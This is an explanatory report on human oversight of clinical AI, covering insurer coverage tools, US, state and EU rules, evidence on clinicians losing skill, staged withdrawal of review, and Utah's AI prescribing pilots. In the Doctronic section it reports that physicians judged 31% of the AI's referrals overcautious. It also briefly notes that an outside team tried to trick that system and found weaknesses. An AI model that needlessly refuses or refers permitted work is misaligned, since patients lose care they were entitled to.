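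UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says nH Predict does not decide coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Only physicians (naviHealth has about 122) can deny it, and UnitedHealth says they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan for patients' return home and to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue.

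Even if all of this is true, the AI may influence who loses coverage. A prediction of 17 days can lead a physician to review a patient's case around day 17 rather than day 30, and physicians can refuse coverage only in the cases they are sent. Potter cites reporting on internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. That pressure would give coordinators reason to refer borderline patients sooner.

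The lawsuit may establish how much influence nH Predict had. Most of the original claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them, but the claims for breach of contract survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the patients access to documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not to its source code (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court left open whether the software decides coverage. According to a Senate report the court cited, UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests the software may have contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures.

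In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December for the request to represent a wider class and a trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates may be postponed, because on 1 September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and required both sides to propose new deadlines.

Lawmakers have responded by requiring a clinician to decide. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually. Federal officials said in February 2024 that private Medicare plans may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay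 but may not end coverage on that prediction alone.

These laws would clearly forbid an AI from issuing denials by itself, but they are less clear about a doctor who signs them quickly. California already required physicians to make these decisions when Cigna's doctors were using PxDx, and the dispute is about whether what they did counts as deciding. SB 1120 specifies what the doctor must consider but sets no minimum time. It also does not cover private Medicare plans, which federal law governs, or the many employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds.

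### When advice counts as a medical device in the US

The FDA's rules also depend on what a clinician is able to review. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and needs no FDA authorisation, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
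- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

An AI that suggests an anticoagulant dose could therefore escape regulation as a device if it shows the doctor the kidney result and the guideline it used. An AI that reads the ultrasound is still regulated as a device. So is one that advises the patient directly or sends the prescription itself, because it is not supporting a professional's decision.

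The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Software for urgent decisions remains a problem because a doctor treating a suspected stroke may have no time to review the recommendation.

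This substitutes the clinician's review for testing before sale. The developer has to make the basis for the advice available, but nobody has to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. The reasons an LLM gives may not be the ones that produced its advice, so a clinician can check them all and still not have reviewed the basis for the advice.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises a similar criticism by Nicholson Price, a law professor, who argues that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate AI. Price cites a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings rather than of the disease. A doctor who sees one X-ray at a time would struggle to discover this flaw, but testing at several hospitals would reveal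 it quickly.

### What EU law will require

European law puts more of the burden on the developer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

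None of this requires a clinician to approve each case. An insulin pump that adjusts doses by itself could comply if its users understand its limits and can suspend it.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. For high-risk AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws, including medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those other laws still apply in the meantime, so a company cannot sell an untested diagnostic AI.

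The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient who suffers a bleed would have to prove that the AI was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence.

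One provision addresses the moral crumple zone by keeping a developer fully liable to the patient even when someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. If a doctor signed the defective prescription without noticing that the dose was wrong, the patient can still recover full compensation from the developer, which may then try to reclaim part of it from the hospital.

The directive does not settle some hard cases. An AI can make a mistake without being defective, since the law requires the safety that people are entitled to expect, not perfection. A court might compare the AI's error rate with a doctor's or with a better AI's. Each country's own law still governs claims against careless doctors and hospitals, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

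### Whether compulsory review protects patients

The case for compulsory review is strongest for refusals of care. An insurer saves money each time it refuses, so it has a reason to automate refusals even if many are wrong. Requiring a doctor to spend ten minutes on each would make refusals more expensive, and the insurer would tend to refuse only when the savings justified the doctor's time. This protects patients even if the doctor never catches an error. The California and Arizona laws also let insurers automate approvals, so patients do not have to wait for a doctor to approve their care. The drawback is that insurers will pay for some useless care and pass the expense on in premiums.

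For treatment, the argument is more evenly balanced. Delay can hurt the patient whichever way the decision goes, and compulsory review may deprive people of care where no clinicians are available to do it. Supporters of compulsory review can reply that a clinician sometimes has information the AI lacks, and that without a legal requirement hospitals would drop the most expensive reviews rather than the least useful ones. A named clinician can also explain the decision to the patient and be disciplined by a licensing board.

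Critics of laws that require a physician's signature can point to the simulation in which primary care physicians missed most of the faulty AI drafts. Under such a law, most of the errors would still have reached patients, but the physicians would have been responsible for them. Developers and hospitals would then have less reason to fix the AI or give physicians more time to review its drafts. The burden may be heaviest at poorer hospitals because, as Price notes, they often lack the staff to test AI locally and leave the job to individual clinicians.

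In the short term, Price proposes keeping clinicians in the loop only if they have clear, limited roles and proper support. In the longer term, regulators would test AI on the assumption that clinicians will provide little oversight, and experts would audit samples of its output. That would place the burden of proof on those able to test the AI, but audits come too late for some patients, such as the woman with the bleed.

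A legislature could keep compulsory review but make it harder for hospitals to use it to shift blame. It could require hospitals to record how long reviews take, what information reviewers can open and how many planted errors they catch. It could also make the hospital liable, rather than the reviewer, when the workload it set made a proper check impossible. Hospitals would still have a reason to pay for reviews that prevent injuries, but much less reason to pay reviewers just to sign off on decisions.

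## Estimate what clinicians will no longer be able to do

Laws that require clinicians to check an AI's output, and hospital plans to return the work to staff if the AI fails, both depend on clinicians still being able to do the task. Clinicians can do it when the AI is introduced, because they were doing it the week before, but they may not be able to five years later.

Lost skill matters even if the AI never breaks down. If years of relying on it reduce the share of its errors that clinicians catch from 40% to 30%, ten more of every 100 errors reach patients, and the clinic won't know unless it measures that share again.

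### Losing a skill, never learning it, or learning it wrong

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing three terms together. Deskilling is losing an ability the clinician already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong pattern from the AI's mistakes.

A doctor who has diagnosed leg clots for 20 years may become slower to suspect one after relying on an AI's list of diagnoses. A trainee who has always had the list may never learn to consider a clot without it. If the AI too often attributes a swollen leg to infection, the trainee may learn to do the same.

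Practice may be enough to restore a skill that has faded, but a doctor who never had the skill has to learn it from the beginning. Mis-skilling is harder to notice because the doctor feels competent. It can also happen late in a career, since an experienced doctor may know too little about a rare disease to correct the AI's judgement.

### A fall in detection in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*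 that each extra percentage point in this rate is associated with about 3% fewer cancers appearing after a colonoscopy.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the AI off in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

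The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free appointments from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The patients were therefore different, and the doctors may have been busier. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this time could significantly affect detection.

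The rate fell by 12 points at the centre where it had been highest, at 39.7%. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why the rate fell further at this centre than at the others, but not why it fell at all four.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which it argues is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The adenoma count is weak evidence against deskilling, because it did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The result for advanced growths is more reassuring, because these growths are more dangerous and doctors found them at almost exactly the same rate as before.

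Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients who had colonoscopies with the AI on, which is puzzling because that is also lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. Either the new patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors were looking less carefully whether the AI was on or not.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skill of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to dismiss other gradual changes in skill, but it also counts against a loss of ability caused by AI. A change in habits seems more plausible. They suggest that people who get used to AI become less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI.

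### No decline in Japan or Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no such drop over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used a running total to track whether doctors' detection was improving. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved even in the rooms without it. Doctors with lower detection rates neither improved nor declined in those rooms.

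The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered only one centre and the team included developers of the AI. Three years of ordinary experience could also have hidden a loss of skill. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the AI distracts them with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually easier to spot than small adenomas, so it may also be that more patients with cancer happened to go to the rooms without AI.

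Doctors in both countries switched between working with and without AI, so switching alone cannot explain the different results. The results might differ because of the upheaval in Poland, or because doctors' attention slips in the first few months and then recovers.

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is withdrawn. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

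| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors at any stage. It helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but their later results were about the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. The trial included only six experienced doctors, so it cannot rule out a lasting fall of up to about five points in their detection rate.

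Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital that withdraws its AI altogether, but not a doctor who has AI one day and not the next. The three studies don't rule out a short-term lapse in attention, but they provide little evidence that experienced doctors suffer a large, lasting loss of skill.

Sánchez searched for studies of skill loss from medical AI and identified only the Polish study as direct evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans.

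### When the gain outweighs the loss

Even if the Polish drop was real, patients may still gain overall, depending on how often doctors work without the AI. Let u be the share of colonoscopies done without it and g the number of percentage points it adds to detection when it is on. If detection falls by 6 points when it is off, the average change is

(1 − u)g − 6u

This is positive if u is less than g/(g + 6).

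Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The difference, g, is 8 points, so patients gain overall if doctors do fewer than 57% of colonoscopies without AI. More recently, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and estimated each product's effect separately. ENDO-AID, the product used in Poland, multiplied detection by 1.26, which would add about 7.4 points to the Polish rate of 28.4%.

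Gains from AI can be much smaller in routine practice. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they did not, across the 17,604 colonoscopies analysed in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*.

| Source of g | Points gained with AI on | Patients gain overall if the share without AI is below |
|---|---|---|
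| 44 pooled trials | 8.0 | 57% |
| 48 pooled trials, ENDO-AID | 7.4 | 55% |
| 48 pooled trials, GI Genius | 4.3 | 42% |
| Routine practice | 2.2 | 27% |

The size of the loss is just as uncertain. The confidence interval from the Polish study runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. With a gain of 7.4 points, the limit is 82% for the smallest loss in that range and 41% for the largest.

The formula also measures g from the doctors' original skill, whereas trials measure it from the same doctors' performance without AI at the time of the trial. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in earlier trials may already have lost some skill, which would make AI look more useful than it is. If those doctors had lost 6 points, a measured gain of 7.4 points would be a true gain of 1.4, and the limit would fall to 19%. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial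 had been using AI.

In Poland, doctors did 47% of colonoscopies without AI in the second period. If AI adds 7.4 percentage points to detection, the formula predicts that the overall detection rate would rise by about one point, but it fell from 28.4% to 24.0%. A clinic should therefore measure its own overall detection rate instead of relying on the formula.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) comes closest to estimating what clinicians will no longer be able to do. It covers US veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly assigned AI devices. Detection rose by 4.2 points at those hospitals and fell by 0.7 points at the others. Because the study measured the effect of having the devices available, its result should already include any drop in detection when doctors worked without them.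 It cannot show how well those doctors would do if the devices were switched off, and Dominitz and colleagues say that deskilling remains undetermined.

A percentage point gained in adenoma detection may not be worth the same as a point lost. AI mostly helps doctors find small adenomas, which are less likely to become dangerous, and Altal and colleagues found no difference for advanced ones. No one has yet shown how the gain or the loss affects deaths from cancer.

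### What happens to trainees

Altal and colleagues pooled five trials in which trainees and other less experienced doctors examined 3,158 patients. Detection was 6.9 points higher with AI, but this result shows only how the doctors performed while using it. Direct causal evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees is still lacking, according to Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*.

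Experiments outside medicine give some reason for concern that using AI makes people perform worse without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which school pupils did better on practice mathematics problems with unrestricted AI, then worse without it than pupils who had never had it. An AI tutor designed to guide pupils largely prevented this harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI for their first 12 fraction problems later solved fewer without it and gave up on more. These effects appeared straight after a short session, so they may reflect reduced effort more than lost ability, and they are weak evidence about years of medical training.

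AI designed for teaching has had better results in medicine. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes trainees learning to stitch a kidney wound with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert would take. They outperformed a control group even in sessions without the guidance. In *AI-driven intelligent training enhances clinical competence in oncology residency*, trainees taught with AI scored 91.2% on a test of retained skills three months later, compared with 76.8% for the control group. The effect on skills seems to depend on whether the AI makes trainees practise or does the task for them.

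*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps not use AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. But if AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 6.9 percentage points, a trainee who does 200 colonoscopies without it will miss every adenoma in about 14 patients in whom AI would have helped them find one, unless a supervisor notices. One compromise would be to show the AI's marks only to the supervisor, who could point out anything the trainee missed.

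### Advice wears skill down, delegation ends the practice

Patients depend on clinicians to catch an advisory AI's mistakes, but using the AI can weaken that skill. Although clinicians still get some practice because they handle every case, they may stop searching independently.

An autonomous AI removes clinicians' practice at the tasks it takes over. *Ontological deskilling* describes how clinicians lose opportunities for repetition and correction when they delegate a task, and how they shift from doing it to supervising it. Their skill should therefore fade further than it would with an advisory AI, though fewer decisions depend on that skill. The people who audit the AI or take over its difficult cases still need the skill, but they have fewer ways to maintain it.

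Partial delegation also changes the kind of practice clinicians get. In the Spanish screening trial, letting AI clear the low-risk mammograms reduced radiologists' readings by 64%. The remaining images contained a higher proportion of cancers, so radiologists might get worse at judging what is normal while staying good at recognising cancer. Trainees would lose many of the easier cases they usually start with.

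### Ways to keep a skill

The simplest remedy is to schedule sessions without AI. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 7.4 percentage points, turning it off for one patient in ten means doctors find adenomas in about seven fewer patients per 1,000. This may not protect their skills, since the Polish doctors worked without AI for nearly half of their patients and their detection rate still fell.

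AI-free sessions may be more useful for measuring skill, if there are enough of them. A clinic would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Few doctors could do that many on occasional AI-free days, so the clinic would have to pool their results or test them on recorded examinations with known growths. Sánchez proposes audits of unassisted competence, though researchers have yet to show that these improve safety. People also tend to concentrate harder during a test, so an audit could miss the lapse in attention that may have caused the Polish drop.

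Simulation is better suited to practising rare emergencies than to maintaining everyday vigilance. *Simulation‐Based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability to Perform Emergency Cricothyrotomy* tested training in opening an airway through the front of the neck. The trainees improved, but they had lost some of the skill after five months, so an annual refresher might not be enough.

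The AI's design may also help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment on recommending exercises in which people later did better on their own if the AI had contrasted its choice with an alternative instead of only justifying it. This approach would not require clinicians to spend time working without AI, but nobody knows whether it works for diagnosis.

### Which skills clinicians could give up

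Losing a skill does not always harm patients. Doctors once counted blood cells under a microscope, and few need to now that laboratory machines do it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI can take over repetitive work such as documentation, billing and scheduling. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes doctors' core competence shifting from memorising facts to checking and adapting what AI produces.

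Checking an AI's work often requires the skill to do that work oneself. A doctor who cannot interpret an ultrasound scan cannot reliably tell when an AI has misread one. Doctors can stop memorising drug doses because they can easily check the AI's answer by looking up the dose, but they have no similarly easy way to check whether a shadow on a scan is a clot.

A clinic can reasonably let clinicians lose a skill if no safeguard depends on it and someone or something else can take over when the AI fails. Clinicians don't need to be able to calculate an insulin dose every few minutes as a pump does, provided that patients know how to inject insulin if the pump stops. It is less reasonable to let doctors lose the ability to spot adenomas, because the AI can mark only what the camera shows, and a doctor who no longer knows where to look for adenomas may never point the camera at them.

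A lost skill is also hard to recover. An experienced doctor who has become careless can start practising the skill again, but once everyone who learned to work without AI has retired, there may be nobody left to teach it.

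## Withdraw human review in stages and be ready to restore it

Clinicians can judge an AI's work best before they come to rely on it, so a clinic that hopes to let an AI act alone should collect its evidence early. It can do this by withdrawing human review one step at a time and going back a step if the results get worse.

| Stage | What happens | What to show before moving on | What sends the AI back |
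|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrict | The clinic picks one task and lists the patients and drugs it covers | Experts can recognise an error, and someone can usually undo it in time | The AI acts outside the list |
| 2. Run unseen | The AI handles real cases, but the treating clinicians don't see its output | Experts who don't know which answer is the AI's judge it at least as safe as current care | Errors concentrated in one group of patients |
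| 3. Review before action | A clinician approves every case | Enough cases without a serious error, and reviewers who catch planted errors | A serious error, even if the reviewer caught it |
| 4. Review after action | The AI acts, and a clinician soon reads every case | Reviewers find problems early enough to prevent most of the harm | A serious error that reaches a patient |
| 5. Audit samples | Clinicians read some of the cases | This stage has no end | More errors than the agreed limit, or a change in the software or the patients |

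An advisory AI stays at stage 3 for good. It still needs the first two stages, because clinicians won't catch all of its errors.

Much of the safety of withdrawing human review depends on which task the AI is given. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more reluctant to test an AI where mistakes would be severe or hard to reverse, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. By that standard, an AI could renew blood pressure tablets for the woman with the swollen calf long before it could start her on an anticoagulant.

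The second stage is the only one in which clinicians decide without the AI's influence, though clinics may be tempted to skip it because nobody benefits from it yet. Once clinicians see the AI's answer before deciding, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. When Google's breast-screening AI ran at 12 sites with its results hidden from clinicians, researchers found, before any woman depended on it, that its threshold was wrong.

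### How much a run of clean cases proves

Suppose reviewers read n cases and find no serious error. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases reviewed, none with a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors still possible per 10,000 cases |
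|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A run of 250 cases with no serious errors is too short to rule out an AI that seriously harms one patient in 100, though it can rule out a much more harmful one. To show that the rate of serious harm is below 1 in 1,000, a clinic needs 3,000 cases with no serious errors, or about 4,700 with one.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share c of them, the bound rises to 3/(cn). Reviewers who catch 40% of serious errors would have to read 7,500 clean cases to support a claim that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and after 250 clean cases the bound would be 3%. A clinic therefore has to know its reviewers' catch rate to interpret a clean run.

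Comparing an AI with a new doctor is fair only up to a point. New doctors don't have to treat 3,000 patients under supervision before renewing a prescription alone, and if doctors make a serious error in 1% of renewals, holding an AI to 0.1% would keep a safer system from patients. But a new doctor has had years of supervised training, and one doctor's repeated mistake affects far fewer patients than an AI's.

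### Whether a doctor checks each renewal in Utah

Accounts of Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, differ on whether doctors are involved. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the system "autonomous" in its abstract, while state officials defended it by saying that a physician approves everything. Under the signed agreement, physicians' involvement falls in stages. They approve every renewal in advance in phase 1, read every one afterwards in phase 2 and check only a sample in phase 3.

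Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after its January launch, so the AI was not yet autonomous in practice. The article also describes phase 2 as review of a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds to the confusion by telling the public that a physician signs and approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set". By that definition, a physician will still have "approved" every renewal in phase 3, including those no physician reads.

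### What Doctronic's first results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

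Doctronic then asked a second physician about the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two accepted the renewal. That figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second physician saw only cases the first had not accepted. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician accepted 91, the second accepted six of the remaining nine, and neither accepted three. If the second physician had reviewed all 100 and also objected to nine, including those three, the other six objections would have been to renewals the first accepted, and both physicians would have approved only 85.

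Still, physicians also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is the right comparison, and the Office's guidance in *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish it. But equal rates of agreement don't show that the disagreements were equally dangerous. Two doctors may disagree over whether a blood test is six weeks overdue, while an AI may fail to ask about the test at all.

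The evidence on severity is encouraging but comes from the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic rated its disagreements as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case on the information the AI had collected. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. An outside team that tried to trick the system found weaknesses, although the Office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

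The Office said in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Most measurements of benefit were scheduled for the pilot's later phases, so the state could decide based on safety data alone.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In the April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, board members argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical assessment and that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals before they begin. The Utah Department of Commerce answered that several medical professionals had reviewed this one, and that it could modify or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board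 in support of stronger safeguards.

The state kept the pilot running but changed it. Officials set up a joint working group with the board, removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, and rewrote the rule for leaving phase 1. Originally, the pilot could leave phase 1 after 250 patients in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the Office's approval.

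The change matters a great deal for riskier drugs, such as the five of the 192 on the original list that prevent clots. If patients had asked for every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for those five. The AI could then have begun renewing anticoagulants without human review, based on its record with other drugs, such as blood pressure tablets.

### First prescriptions for acne

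In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI in Utah to prescribe drugs that patients have not taken before. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their faces. The AI assesses their acne, chooses a treatment and checks on them every week.

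An AI that starts treatment takes over more judgement than one that renews it, because nobody has yet diagnosed the patient or seen how she tolerates the drug. The state has compensated by choosing a mild condition, acne. The AI may prescribe only creams and gels, and must choose from treatment plans that people approved in advance. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The harm from a wrong choice is usually sore skin, so this first prescription is less dangerous than many renewals.

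Sources disagree on how closely physicians will review the AI's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each prescription for the first 100 patients, daily retrospective reviews for the next 500, and then a weekly sample. The state describes two independent physicians approving each prescription at first, then weekly reviews, and then a monthly audit of at least 10%. In both versions, physicians approve every prescription at first, so for now it is accurate to say that patients get prescriptions "without a doctor's visit" but not "without a doctor".

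Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Zaid Fadul, its chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Fadul would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in using the AI for urinary infections and influenza, while the company is exploring birth control. Each expansion would need its own evidence, because being able to grade acne from a photograph doesn't show that the AI can spot a kidney infection. In a commentary that TechTarget quotes, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

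### How Utah's thresholds compare with the evidence needed

A third company, Legion Health, has the clearest numerical targets, which the Utah Department of Commerce published. Its AI also renews prescriptions and refers patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or mania.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed before action | 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | 250 requests | 100 patients |
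| Pass mark | No figure in the agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions |
| Reviewed after action | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | 500 patients |
| Later audits | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Upper bound on serious errors after a clean first stage | 1.2% per group | 1.2% | 3% |

None of these first stages comes close to showing a rate as low as 1 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but for anticoagulants a bound of 1.2% is too weak to justify acting before review, unless ordinary renewals turn out to be just as unsafe.

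A clinic also needs a separate limit for serious errors, because the pass marks count disagreements without regard to severity. Legion's AI could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, whether they were trivial or would have killed someone. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail Legion's test, although many of the disagreements were only requests for more information.

Nolla's rule that no exclusion may be missed is closer to what is needed, but few patients will test it. If one applicant in 50 is pregnant, the first 100 patients will test the pregnancy exclusion about twice. The Office says it wants results across "hundreds of cases", but 100 patients could supply that many only if most of them received several prescriptions. Testers can check the exclusions more often by adding invented applicants who should all be turned away.

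### Who should have the power to approve an AI

Utah's agreements are temporary experiments. Each lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, and Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026. A permanent arrangement needs a body that can both grant and withdraw an AI's permission to prescribe.

In JAMA in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing system for clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel both support it, though they disagree about how much doctors add to an accurate AI. Utah's slides for the board list physician-style licensing as one of the state's long-term options. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the division that disciplines doctors would enforce the rules afterwards. The residency would serve much the same purpose as stages 3 and 4.

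Licensing would replace dozens of private negotiations with one public standard, and the state already has about 40 new proposals to assess. Eric Bressman, a physician quoted by TechTarget, also argues for common standards, which medicine adopted to protect patients from unproven practitioners.

Licensing an AI differs from licensing a doctor in several ways. A medical licence is broad because doctors are expected to recognise the limits of their competence. An AI can be excellent at one task and dangerous at the next, so it would need a licence for each task. A developer can also replace the licensed model with a different one overnight. The most awkward problem is that a regulator might hesitate to suspend an AI even with good reason to act. Suspending a doctor inconveniences that doctor's patients, but suspending an AI that treats half a million people could leave them all without care.

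Federal law is a separate obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI count as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. Supporters can point out that this requires two permissions, but the bill sets out no stages of review and no conditions for withdrawing permission, so both would depend on how the FDA and each state used their powers.

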